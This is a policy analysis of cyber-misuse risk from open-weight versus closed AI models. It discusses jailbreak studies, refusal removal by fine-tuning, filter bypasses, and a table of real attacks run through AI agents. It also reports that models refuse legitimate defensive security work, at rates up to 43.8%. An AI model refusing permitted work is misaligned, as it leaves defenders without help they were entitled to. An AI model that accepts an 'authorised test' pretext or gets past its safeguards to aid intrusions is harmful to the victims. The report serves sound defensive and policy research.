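The other figures are averages over many models, so the last row isn't a before-and-after comparison. Two models are also a small sample, and compliance doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Still, compliance rates of 89% and 100% indicate that very little of the original protection was left.

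Openness did not determine how the unmodified models ranked. Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the modified ones. A developer can evidently train an open model to refuse about as consistently as a closed one, but it can't stop later users from removing that training.

Models in the benchmark refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms or improvising chemical weapons. The jump from 17% to 42% resembles CAISI's result with GLM-5.2, since in both cases the stated purpose mattered more than the technical content. Tech Against Terrorism covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list and considers its figures conservative because a real user could rephrase a question or keep asking.

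### How well closed models' safeguards hold

Defenders of open release often reply that closed models' safeguards fail too, and testing supports this. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, and the ones AISI found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

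The effort required to break safeguards has risen sharply for some models. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later system's took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The improvement came from companies' investment in defences, and more capable models were not necessarily harder to break.

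Protection also varies within a single model. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher described a closed model whose biology safeguards took about five hours to break, while its safeguards against other kinds of harm were much easier to break. This matters for hacking because filters have to allow its many legitimate uses. AISI's attacks took very little time on both open-weight models and the less well defended closed ones.

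The clearest 2026 figures on jailbreak costs come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models. It estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber or biology.

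| Closed model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These figures support part of the case for open release. If a criminal can get comparable help from a closed model for $24, an open model of similar ability adds less risk than a comparison with Claude would suggest. The marginal risk depends on the least protected alternative that can do the job. Even $14,000 would not deter a state or a successful ransomware gang. FAR.AI adds that its estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort, and that for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

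However, FAR.AI's estimates cover only part of what an attacker would spend to use a jailbreak, because they don't include the accounts the attacker might lose along the way. AISI tests safeguards in partnership with the companies, so its experts have little reason to fear a ban. There seem to be no public figures on how many attempts an ordinary criminal gets before a ban, or how soon banned users return under another name.

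A long attack gives the developer more chances to notice. Suppose a jailbreak gets each request past the filters 90% of the time, independently of the other requests. An attack that takes 32 requests would then avoid being blocked only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). The attacker can try again after a block, but each block also warns the developer, who may close the account. If the jailbreak exploits a general blind spot in the filters, however, the results aren't independent, and every request could get through.

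#### Repairs

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of what a developer can do after somebody finds a bypass. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with strong filters around the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

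Anthropic says the bypass was minor and that every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a company could repair a serious failure. It is much better evidence that the company still controlled its model. Within days of a government order it had cut off every user, and within three weeks it had changed the filters for all of them.

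The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably innocent, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post on its hacking safeguards, Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart among the benign uses that the filters are not meant to block. Yet its models' safeguards blocked much of Hugging Face's work of this kind in July.

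A simple model helps to compare imperfect safeguards with missing ones. Let f be the number of days attackers need to find a new bypass, and r the number of days the developer needs to notice and repair it. Attackers then have access for this share of the time:

r / (r + f)

If attackers need 30 days to find a bypass and the developer needs three to fix it, the attackers have access about 9% of the time. If the developer also needs 30 days, because the attackers keep the bypass secret, they have access half the time. The developer can't fix a model that people have already downloaded, so once somebody has removed the refusals, attackers have access effectively 100% of the time. A closed model whose developer neglects its safeguards isn't much better. But every weakness FAR.AI found has a known defence that another company already uses, so the developers of Grok and Gemini could fix theirs.

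UK AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every such model is well protected. Strong safeguards on the best closed models are still useful, even if temporary, because they can delay easy misuse while defenders prepare. An open-weight release of similar ability ends that delay, even if the closed model's filters still work perfectly.

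### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If outsiders can remove refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two words associated with biological threats. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of them and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

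The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology related to weapons, and on one type of test they did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering remained substantially effective through more than ten times as much retraining as earlier protections had withstood.

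Filtering gave much weaker protection when the researchers supplied the missing information. Given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as a capable model would be expected to. An attacker could supply the same information with a search tool, although they could also read the papers without the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. This stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text. Teaching the models false biology instead did not help, and often improved their test scores.

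Even 10,000 steps takes fairly little computing power. A similar attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, though a near-frontier model would cost much more to retrain than a small one. Good training material may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce and contain only fairly harmless substitutes for the knowledge a weapon-maker would need.

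The experiment also used small models far from the frontier, and measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Larger models might infer some of the missing facts from harmless text, but nobody knows how often. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites other studies in which filtering greatly reduced knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but also one that found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. These results are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how. Filtering seems to work better when it removes a whole area of science than when it removes a narrow topic.

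### Training that resists later change

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the protection hard to undo. Some simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until that fine-tuning works badly. Developers of these defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

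One reason for the difference is that developers of a defence usually train the model against a narrow set of attacks, while a real attacker can choose any other. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that other simple attacks could easily break leading defences of this type. Researchers have also used such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of tests, run on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concluded that ready-made safeguards still typically fail across the range of changes a user could make.

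Few developers publish evidence of how well their own safeguards withstand tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful uses as a test before release. For the Chinese models that now lead, outsiders have to test the safeguards themselves after the weights are public.

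### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, such as how a particular virus spreads. Rudeness and a willingness to go along with harmful requests are general tendencies rather than knowledge of this kind, and experiments that filtered toxic text have not produced reliably safer models.

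Hacking ability is partly factual knowledge, but much of it is general programming skill. A model that can explain how a program uses memory, find a bug and test a fix has most of what it needs to find a security flaw. Removing programming material from the training data would make the model worse at the work most customers want it for. Defenders also need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four risk categories and says that, in the high-risk dual-use category, legitimate work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Filtering training data can't account for either factor.

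A model that lacks some hacking knowledge can also acquire it more easily. Descriptions of known flaws and ways to exploit them are widely available online. An agent with a search tool can look them up during an attack, and an attacker has plenty of material to retrain a model. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.2's exploit writing through further training alone.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a real test of filtering hacking material out of training data. Moonshot said it had removed such material, but AISI still found the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5. The company may have removed only a little, and the model might have been stronger without the filtering.

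## Recorded misuse of open and closed models

Attackers have used both open and closed models in real operations, but most of the well-documented cases involve closed models. Open-model cases are fewer and described in less detail. In some of the most striking recent attacks, nobody has identified the model. The Hugging Face breach was an accident, so it does not count as misuse.

### Cases from 2025

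In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported on malware that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. When run, the malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands for collecting information and documents from the machine. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The model probably added little, because a competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance.

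A month later the security company ESET announced what looked like the first ransomware powered by AI. The program, PromptLock, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to write its attack code while it ran. It turned out to be a research prototype with no victims. Researchers at New York University had built it and uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site.

The third case was far more serious and involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had tricked Claude Code, its programming agent, into helping them attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. NDTV's syndicated news story *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. Only a few of the attempted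 break-ins succeeded.

### The record in 2026

The big American developers now publish regular reports on misuse. Anthropic has reported on operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines evidence from the company's Gemini models with its investigations of breaches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scams and propaganda campaigns.

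Security companies use evidence from victims and from attackers' own machines. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker's exposed server. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 told reporters about several Chinese groups. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) summarises an investigation by the Israeli company Dream into an attack on Taiwan's government.

| Date | Attacker | Model | What the model did | Effect | Source |
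|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Suspected Russian military hackers | Qwen2.5-Coder (open) | Supplied commands to malware | Unknown | CERT-UA |
| September 2025 | Chinese state-backed hackers | Claude (closed) | Most of the hacking | About 30 targets, few breached | NDTV |
| Late 2025 | Chinese police propaganda teams | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 (open, unconfirmed) | Monitoring, profiling, translation, writing | Mixed; some posts had almost no audience | OpenAI |
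| Spring 2026 | One French-speaking activist | Claude (closed) | Helped break in and build a site exposing political opponents | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |
| By August 2026 | Russian espionage group | Claude (closed) | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data | Over 300,000 identity records from one government agency | Anthropic |
| By August 2026 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Claude (closed) | Searched for credentials, took data | One breach exposed about 200 other organisations | Anthropic |
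| By August 2026 | Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Claude (closed) | Hunted for unknown software flaws | About 50 targets; student data stolen | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Chinese-speaking hacker | DeepSeek (open) | Chose flaws and targets, tried to break in | The model's attempts failed | Unit 42 |
| Reported May 2026 | Criminals | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Helped find a flaw and exploit it | Google may have prevented its use | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
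| July 2026 | Suspected Chinese hackers | Unknown | Up to eight agents broke into Taiwanese government systems | At least 85 accounts, over 2,500 personnel records | Kang Lee |
| Reported August 2026 | Chinese state-linked groups | DeepSeek and others (open) | Reconnaissance, exploit writing | Attacks more than doubled | NDTV |
| Reported August 2026 | A group called Slime22 | Claude (closed) | Moved through a Taiwanese company's network | Deeper access after a breach | NDTV |

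#### Closed models

In the attacks Anthropic described, the attackers used models to carry out familiar methods, such as exploiting stolen passwords and unpatched devices. In one break-in, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. The Russian group had agents check whether security software detected its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until it went unnoticed.

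According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, Microsoft reported in March 2026 that attackers used AI at every stage of their work but that people still controlled targets, objectives and deployment. Anthropic agrees that people still choose the targets and decide how to profit, but in most of its cases the model directed or carried out the attack itself.

Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It bases that judgement on the amount of work involved, since nobody can rerun the attacks without Claude to test this. Some of that work was already automated. Kang Lee describes a Chinese contractor group that scanned American networks from 2018 to June 2026 with a system built by human engineers.

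In the hacking cases in Anthropic's report, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. By July 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, although it was less reliable on long attacks. The cases therefore show what people can do in real networks with roughly the level of ability that anyone can now download.

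#### Open models

Unit 42 gives the fullest account of an attacker using an open-weight model. The attacker, based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, ran DeepSeek through an open-source agent program and sent it orders over Telegram. On May 7 the agent picked a recently published flaw, found one machine running a vulnerable version of the software, and failed to break in because of how the owner had configured it. The agent then compared ten product families and chose a more widely used product. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems running that product and failed again because the pages it needed required a login.

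The same hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, but this work did not lead to any successful break-ins. Unit 42 considers the failure narrow because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

The case is limited evidence about open weights because the hacker used DeepSeek's own online service. The malware in Ukraine likewise reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service. DeepSeek could have sold its service without publishing any weights, and it could have monitored the requests. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose the model because its safeguards were minimal. A closed model with equally weak safeguards might have served the hacker equally well.

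TeamT5's account suggests heavier use. The company says Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for routine tasks and malware development. It also says it has obtained scripts and logs that show such groups using DeepSeek. One group used it to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

If the models caused the increase, this is the clearest sign so far that open models lead to more attacks. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as new orders or more staff, and the published account does not compare these groups with others that did not use AI. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used. It had seen no attacks that used Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

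#### When a closed model refuses

A model's refusal can move an operation elsewhere without stopping it. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

The user's other documents described teams that relied on locally run AI models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it did not establish which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT in the Takaichi campaign. The campaign had little effect, and the YouTube videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each.

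Similarly, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some of the Zhuhai hacker's requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was part of the campaign, but the hacker could still use DeepSeek. Both cases support the argument that one company's safeguards prevent less misuse when a less protected model is available, whether or not that model's weights are public.

### Who can see misuse

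Closed-model developers keep logs, which let Anthropic analyze 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can do a similar analysis for private copies of GLM-5.2. Even when attackers use a Chinese company's own service, the public learns nothing from any logs the company may have. Kang Lee argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace because their developers do not report criminal use.

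In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) predicted that by 2026 attackers would run their models locally and this kind of visibility into misuse would disappear. In September 2026, Anthropic could still describe misuse in seven areas, from espionage to scams, but its report cannot show how many other attackers had switched to local models.

Developers also see only part of the misuse of their own models. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests appeared to come from those customers. Google found groups that pooled accounts from several developers and registered new ones automatically. Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones.

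Differences in detection rates can distort a count of known cases. The table contains six cases with a closed model, four with an open one and two with an unknown one. If investigators learned of one in ten operations that use closed models and one in a hundred that use open ones, the known cases would represent 60 closed-model operations and 400 open-model ones. If they learned of one in ten in both groups, the totals would be 60 and 40. Nobody knows the real rates, so the count cannot show which kind of model attackers use more.

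Attackers' own files are a better guide because they do not depend on a developer's logs. DeepSeek was the main model on the server Unit 42 found, and it was prominent in the material TeamT5 obtained. The security company CyCraft found a third collection on a public shared drive, with thousands of screenshots from a Chinese startup of about ten people that sold hacking tools. The screenshots showed the startup using ChatGPT to help decrypt messages from a Western think tank.

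Open models are more prominent in these files than in the American developers' reports, as one would expect if the reports are biased. But all three collections come from Chinese hackers, who have a special reason to use Chinese models. OpenAI does not allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks companies under Chinese control. The files are therefore weak evidence of which models hackers elsewhere, such as a Russian ransomware gang, would choose.

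### Traces of a private copy

When someone runs a model privately, the developer has no log of its use, but other evidence can remain. Police who seize a computer may find the weights, the agent's instructions and a record of its work. If the attacker rented the server, the rental company has billing records. Agents can also make mistakes that expose their users. Unit 42 found the Zhuhai hacker because the agent made the hacker's entire home directory available on the internet in response to an order. The directory contained target lists, passwords for AI services and logs of the attacks.

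Malware that queries a model while it runs usually has to specify the model or the server that hosts it. This is how investigators knew that the program in Ukraine used Qwen and that PromptLock used gpt-oss. Closed models can be identified in the same way. Google identified the version of Gemini that Android spyware called PROMPTSPY was using, and disabled the attacker's accounts and other resources.

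Code that a model wrote before an attack can be hard to trace to a particular model. Google's analysts were confident that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The exploit was written in a textbook style, with long explanations and an invented severity score. These features suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't show which one, because many models write this way.

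Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language criminal forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show interest rather than successful attacks.

Sellers' claims are even less reliable. The makers of a criminal service called Xanthorox advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. Aktagon's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a summary of Google's February report, states that investigators found it used several commercial products, including Gemini. Anyone counting advertisements would have wrongly recorded Xanthorox as misuse of a self-hosted model.

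Attackers who use several models may also reveal their use of one to the developer of another. OpenAI saw the reports about DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 because their author wanted ChatGPT to edit them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek.

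### Rare, or only invisible?

Investigators often cannot recognise misuse of open models, so the short list of cases does not show that such misuse is rare. Dream reconstructed the July attack on Taiwan in enough detail to count the agents and stolen records, but could not determine which model the agents ran on. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised security test, a trick that has worked on both open and closed models.

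It is also early to judge, because most of the cases in the table began before the release of GLM-5.2 and reports often appear months after an attack. Anthropic's September report includes operations that the company stopped the previous December. If somebody used Kimi K3.1 Pro in an attack in November, investigators may not publish anything about it until well into 2027.

Victims notice stolen data and locked computers whichever model the attacker used, so a very large increase in successful attacks would be hard to miss. But people could easily attribute a moderate increase to other causes. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against a sudden catastrophe than against a steady rise in ordinary crime.

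The lack of evidence doesn't prove that misuse is widespread but unseen, either, and attackers' behaviour gives some reason to doubt it. Many still go to great trouble to use closed models. Anthropic describes a market in stolen keys, and a Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT through VPNs, although Chinese models were available at home. These people would have had little reason to go to such trouble if open models met all their needs.

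This evidence is also biased, because attackers who are satisfied with a private copy of an open model do not steal Claude keys. Some of it also predates GLM-5.2. Even so, it shows that well into 2026 many attackers still thought closed models were worth the extra effort and risk.

Attackers' lack of skill may also limit misuse. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-made exploits and malware researchers had seen were not very good, and that attackers' skill with AI had not caught up with their ambitions. Lawfare similarly concluded around the same time that open-weight models sped up experts' work but could not run fully automated campaigns on request. AISI's December results for K3.1 Pro weaken the conclusion about automated campaigns for small, poorly defended networks, at least in simulation.

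The cases show that some Chinese hackers, including state-linked groups, already use open models and save labour by doing so. None shows anyone running a near-frontier model privately and causing serious damage that would otherwise have been impossible. The cases are too few, and their discovery depended too much on who was looking, to support a firm estimate of how common such attacks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that criminals and state-linked attackers actively use AI, but that systematic data on how often AI contributes to crime remain limited.

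### Abusive images

The clearest record of misuse after an open release concerns sexual-abuse imagery, which people make with image generators rather than near-frontier language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It has warned since 2023 that offenders favour open image models, which they can run offline and fine-tune on pictures of a particular child. Closed services have also been misused. Tech Edition (2025) reports that Microsoft uncovered a group that used stolen API keys to get around safety controls and make abusive images. The lesson for language models is that people will remove safeguards and share the results when a model is cheap to run and does what they want. The comparison is limited, however, because an image generator can run on a home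 computer and making the image is already the abuse, whereas a hacker needs much more hardware and still has to get past a victim's defences. Investigators can also count abusive images made on private machines because the images circulate, but they can't tell from a stolen database which model, if any, helped to steal it.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them about losses from cybercrime under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts of the losses that victims will report to the FBI.

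| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. If they kept growing at that rate, roughly 27% a year, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median forecast is lower than this even under rapid progress, so the experts expect growth to slow in both scenarios. But they give a one-in-four chance that losses under rapid progress will reach $93 billion or more.

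The experts also estimated the chance of a much larger event by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected people to use AI deliberately as a weapon.

The $24 billion gap between the two forecasts for 2031 is the expected effect of faster AI progress as a whole. The survey had no question about how much of it would come from open-weight models. Many respondents expected deception to be a main cause of future losses, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. Criminals can already write convincing messages with older and smaller open models, so releasing a near-frontier one may add less to this kind of fraud than to hacking.

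## What defenders gain from open models, and what they risk

Defensive uses of open models are better documented than attacks, because defenders often publish their results while attackers have reason to hide theirs. A security team that holds a model's weights can avoid refusals and keep its work private, among other benefits. Marginal risk depends on how much of this defenders could get another way.

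### Security work that closed models refuse

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security work, as they did at Hugging Face. It used 2,390 legitimate requests from an American college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for hardening a system, which means closing off ways to attack it. The models refused no requests for log analysis, but Hugging Face's log was full of live attack code.

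The models seemed to refuse more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that did not. Removing the statement from the first group cut its refusal rate to 13.7%. Tech Against Terrorism found the reverse with harmful requests, which models answered more often when the user described them as research, another claim the models could not check.

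In the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, so an open model can also refuse legitimate work until somebody retrains it. These rates are a poor guide to 2026, because all three models date from 2024 and developers have since added separate filters for hacking. There seems to be no comparable count for newer models, but individual complaints suggest that false alarms continue. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes Claude's filter blocking a request to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git, a common program for tracking changes to code.

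### Finding and repairing flaws

Defenders can also use open models to search their own software for flaws before an attacker does. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) gathered evidence on this from more than 50,000 sources. AI agents did most of the reading, and two authors checked the results. In April 2026, Chrome's developers confirmed flaws that an agent running on Kimi K2.5 had reported. By October, 94.5% of the flaws that DeepSeek V4 Pro reported in one large body of working software had proved to be real.

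Outside firms confirmed a slightly lower share, 90.6%, of 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview. The difference doesn't show that DeepSeek's model is better, because Mythos Preview was searching code that experts had already examined for years, and neither figure measures how many flaws each model missed.

The evidence on repairs is thinner. On a benchmark of real flaws, DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lbath and colleagues infer that open models can patch real software without human help, but they had no direct evidence of one doing so.

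Much defensive work does not require open weights. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, customers can use ordinary Claude models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. For a company willing to send its code to Anthropic, the main benefit of an open model is therefore a lower price. Open models help more when a defender wants to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, because Claude may block that without special permission.

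### Secrets, cost and research

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it keeps customer data from Claude Fable for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy causes real problems with customers. A hospital whose logs contain patient records could avoid this retention by running an open model on its own servers.

Evidence on whether open models cost less is mixed. AISI found GLM-5.2 about 60% cheaper per task than Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that CAISI had found the opposite a year earlier, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini costing 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results. Free weights don't guarantee lower costs because users still pay for computing, and a weaker model may need more of it.

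Researchers can also test an open model separately from the service around it. The security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some cases it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning before refusing. Because no outside filter was running, CrowdStrike could conclude that the refusals came from the weights.

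Safety research on open models can also benefit users of closed models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that closed-model developers frequently adopt safety techniques from open ones. But much of this research can use small or older models, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they filtered biology out of training data, so it is a weaker reason to release each new near-frontier model.

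### When a supplier withdraws a model

Anthropic received the US government's order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and announced the same day that it was cutting off every customer. The government did not explain its security concern in detail in the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

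The interruption lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that before the interruption ended, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Even trustworthy defenders abroad could not join that group.

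The practical loss was probably small for most security teams. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had already been passing some cybersecurity questions to it. Customers could also switch to OpenAI. Organisations that relied on Mythos 5 for its greater hacking ability had more to lose.

Still, the episode shows that a customer can lose access to a closed model within hours, through no fault of its own. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days into the interruption, and neither government could have switched off a downloaded copy. Even an older open model would have served as a fallback for many tasks. The power to withdraw a closed model also lets its developer stop misuse, so defenders can't be certain of keeping a model that is easy to recall.

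Defenders can keep using an open model they have downloaded, but they have no guarantee of getting its successor. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, defenders' existing copies would gradually fall behind the attackers' models.

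### Vetted access

Until October 2026, Anthropic's vetted-access scheme had one level, which covered certain Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three, and they include recent versions of Mythos.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Two days |
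| Red Team Access | Organisations; up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations; up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Defense Access would cover the kind of work Hugging Face was doing in July. Individuals need a government identity document, and organisations must prove they are registered businesses. Applicants must also meet security rules, such as replacing their access keys at least every seven days. The Red Team tier adds background checks and evidence of professional testing. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier, which may put off some foreign organisations.

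No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion or physical damage, and few defenders would want them. Mistaken blocks are more of a problem, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and filters on permitted work. Approval at first covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients has to apply again, which takes about a week, and it cannot yet offer a product that lets those clients instruct the model directly. These limits matter to small organisations, which usually depend on such firms.

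Getting approval in two days is quick for a company that applies in advance but slow during an attack. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about that long. Anthropic can sometimes approve people faster. A researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and had approval by the afternoon.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also gave approved users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. Individuals verify their identity, while organisations submit a form and wait for OpenAI's approval. By September OpenAI was also running Defense Factory,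 a repair system for partners. Lbath and colleagues report a rollback rate of 0.53% for its fixes.

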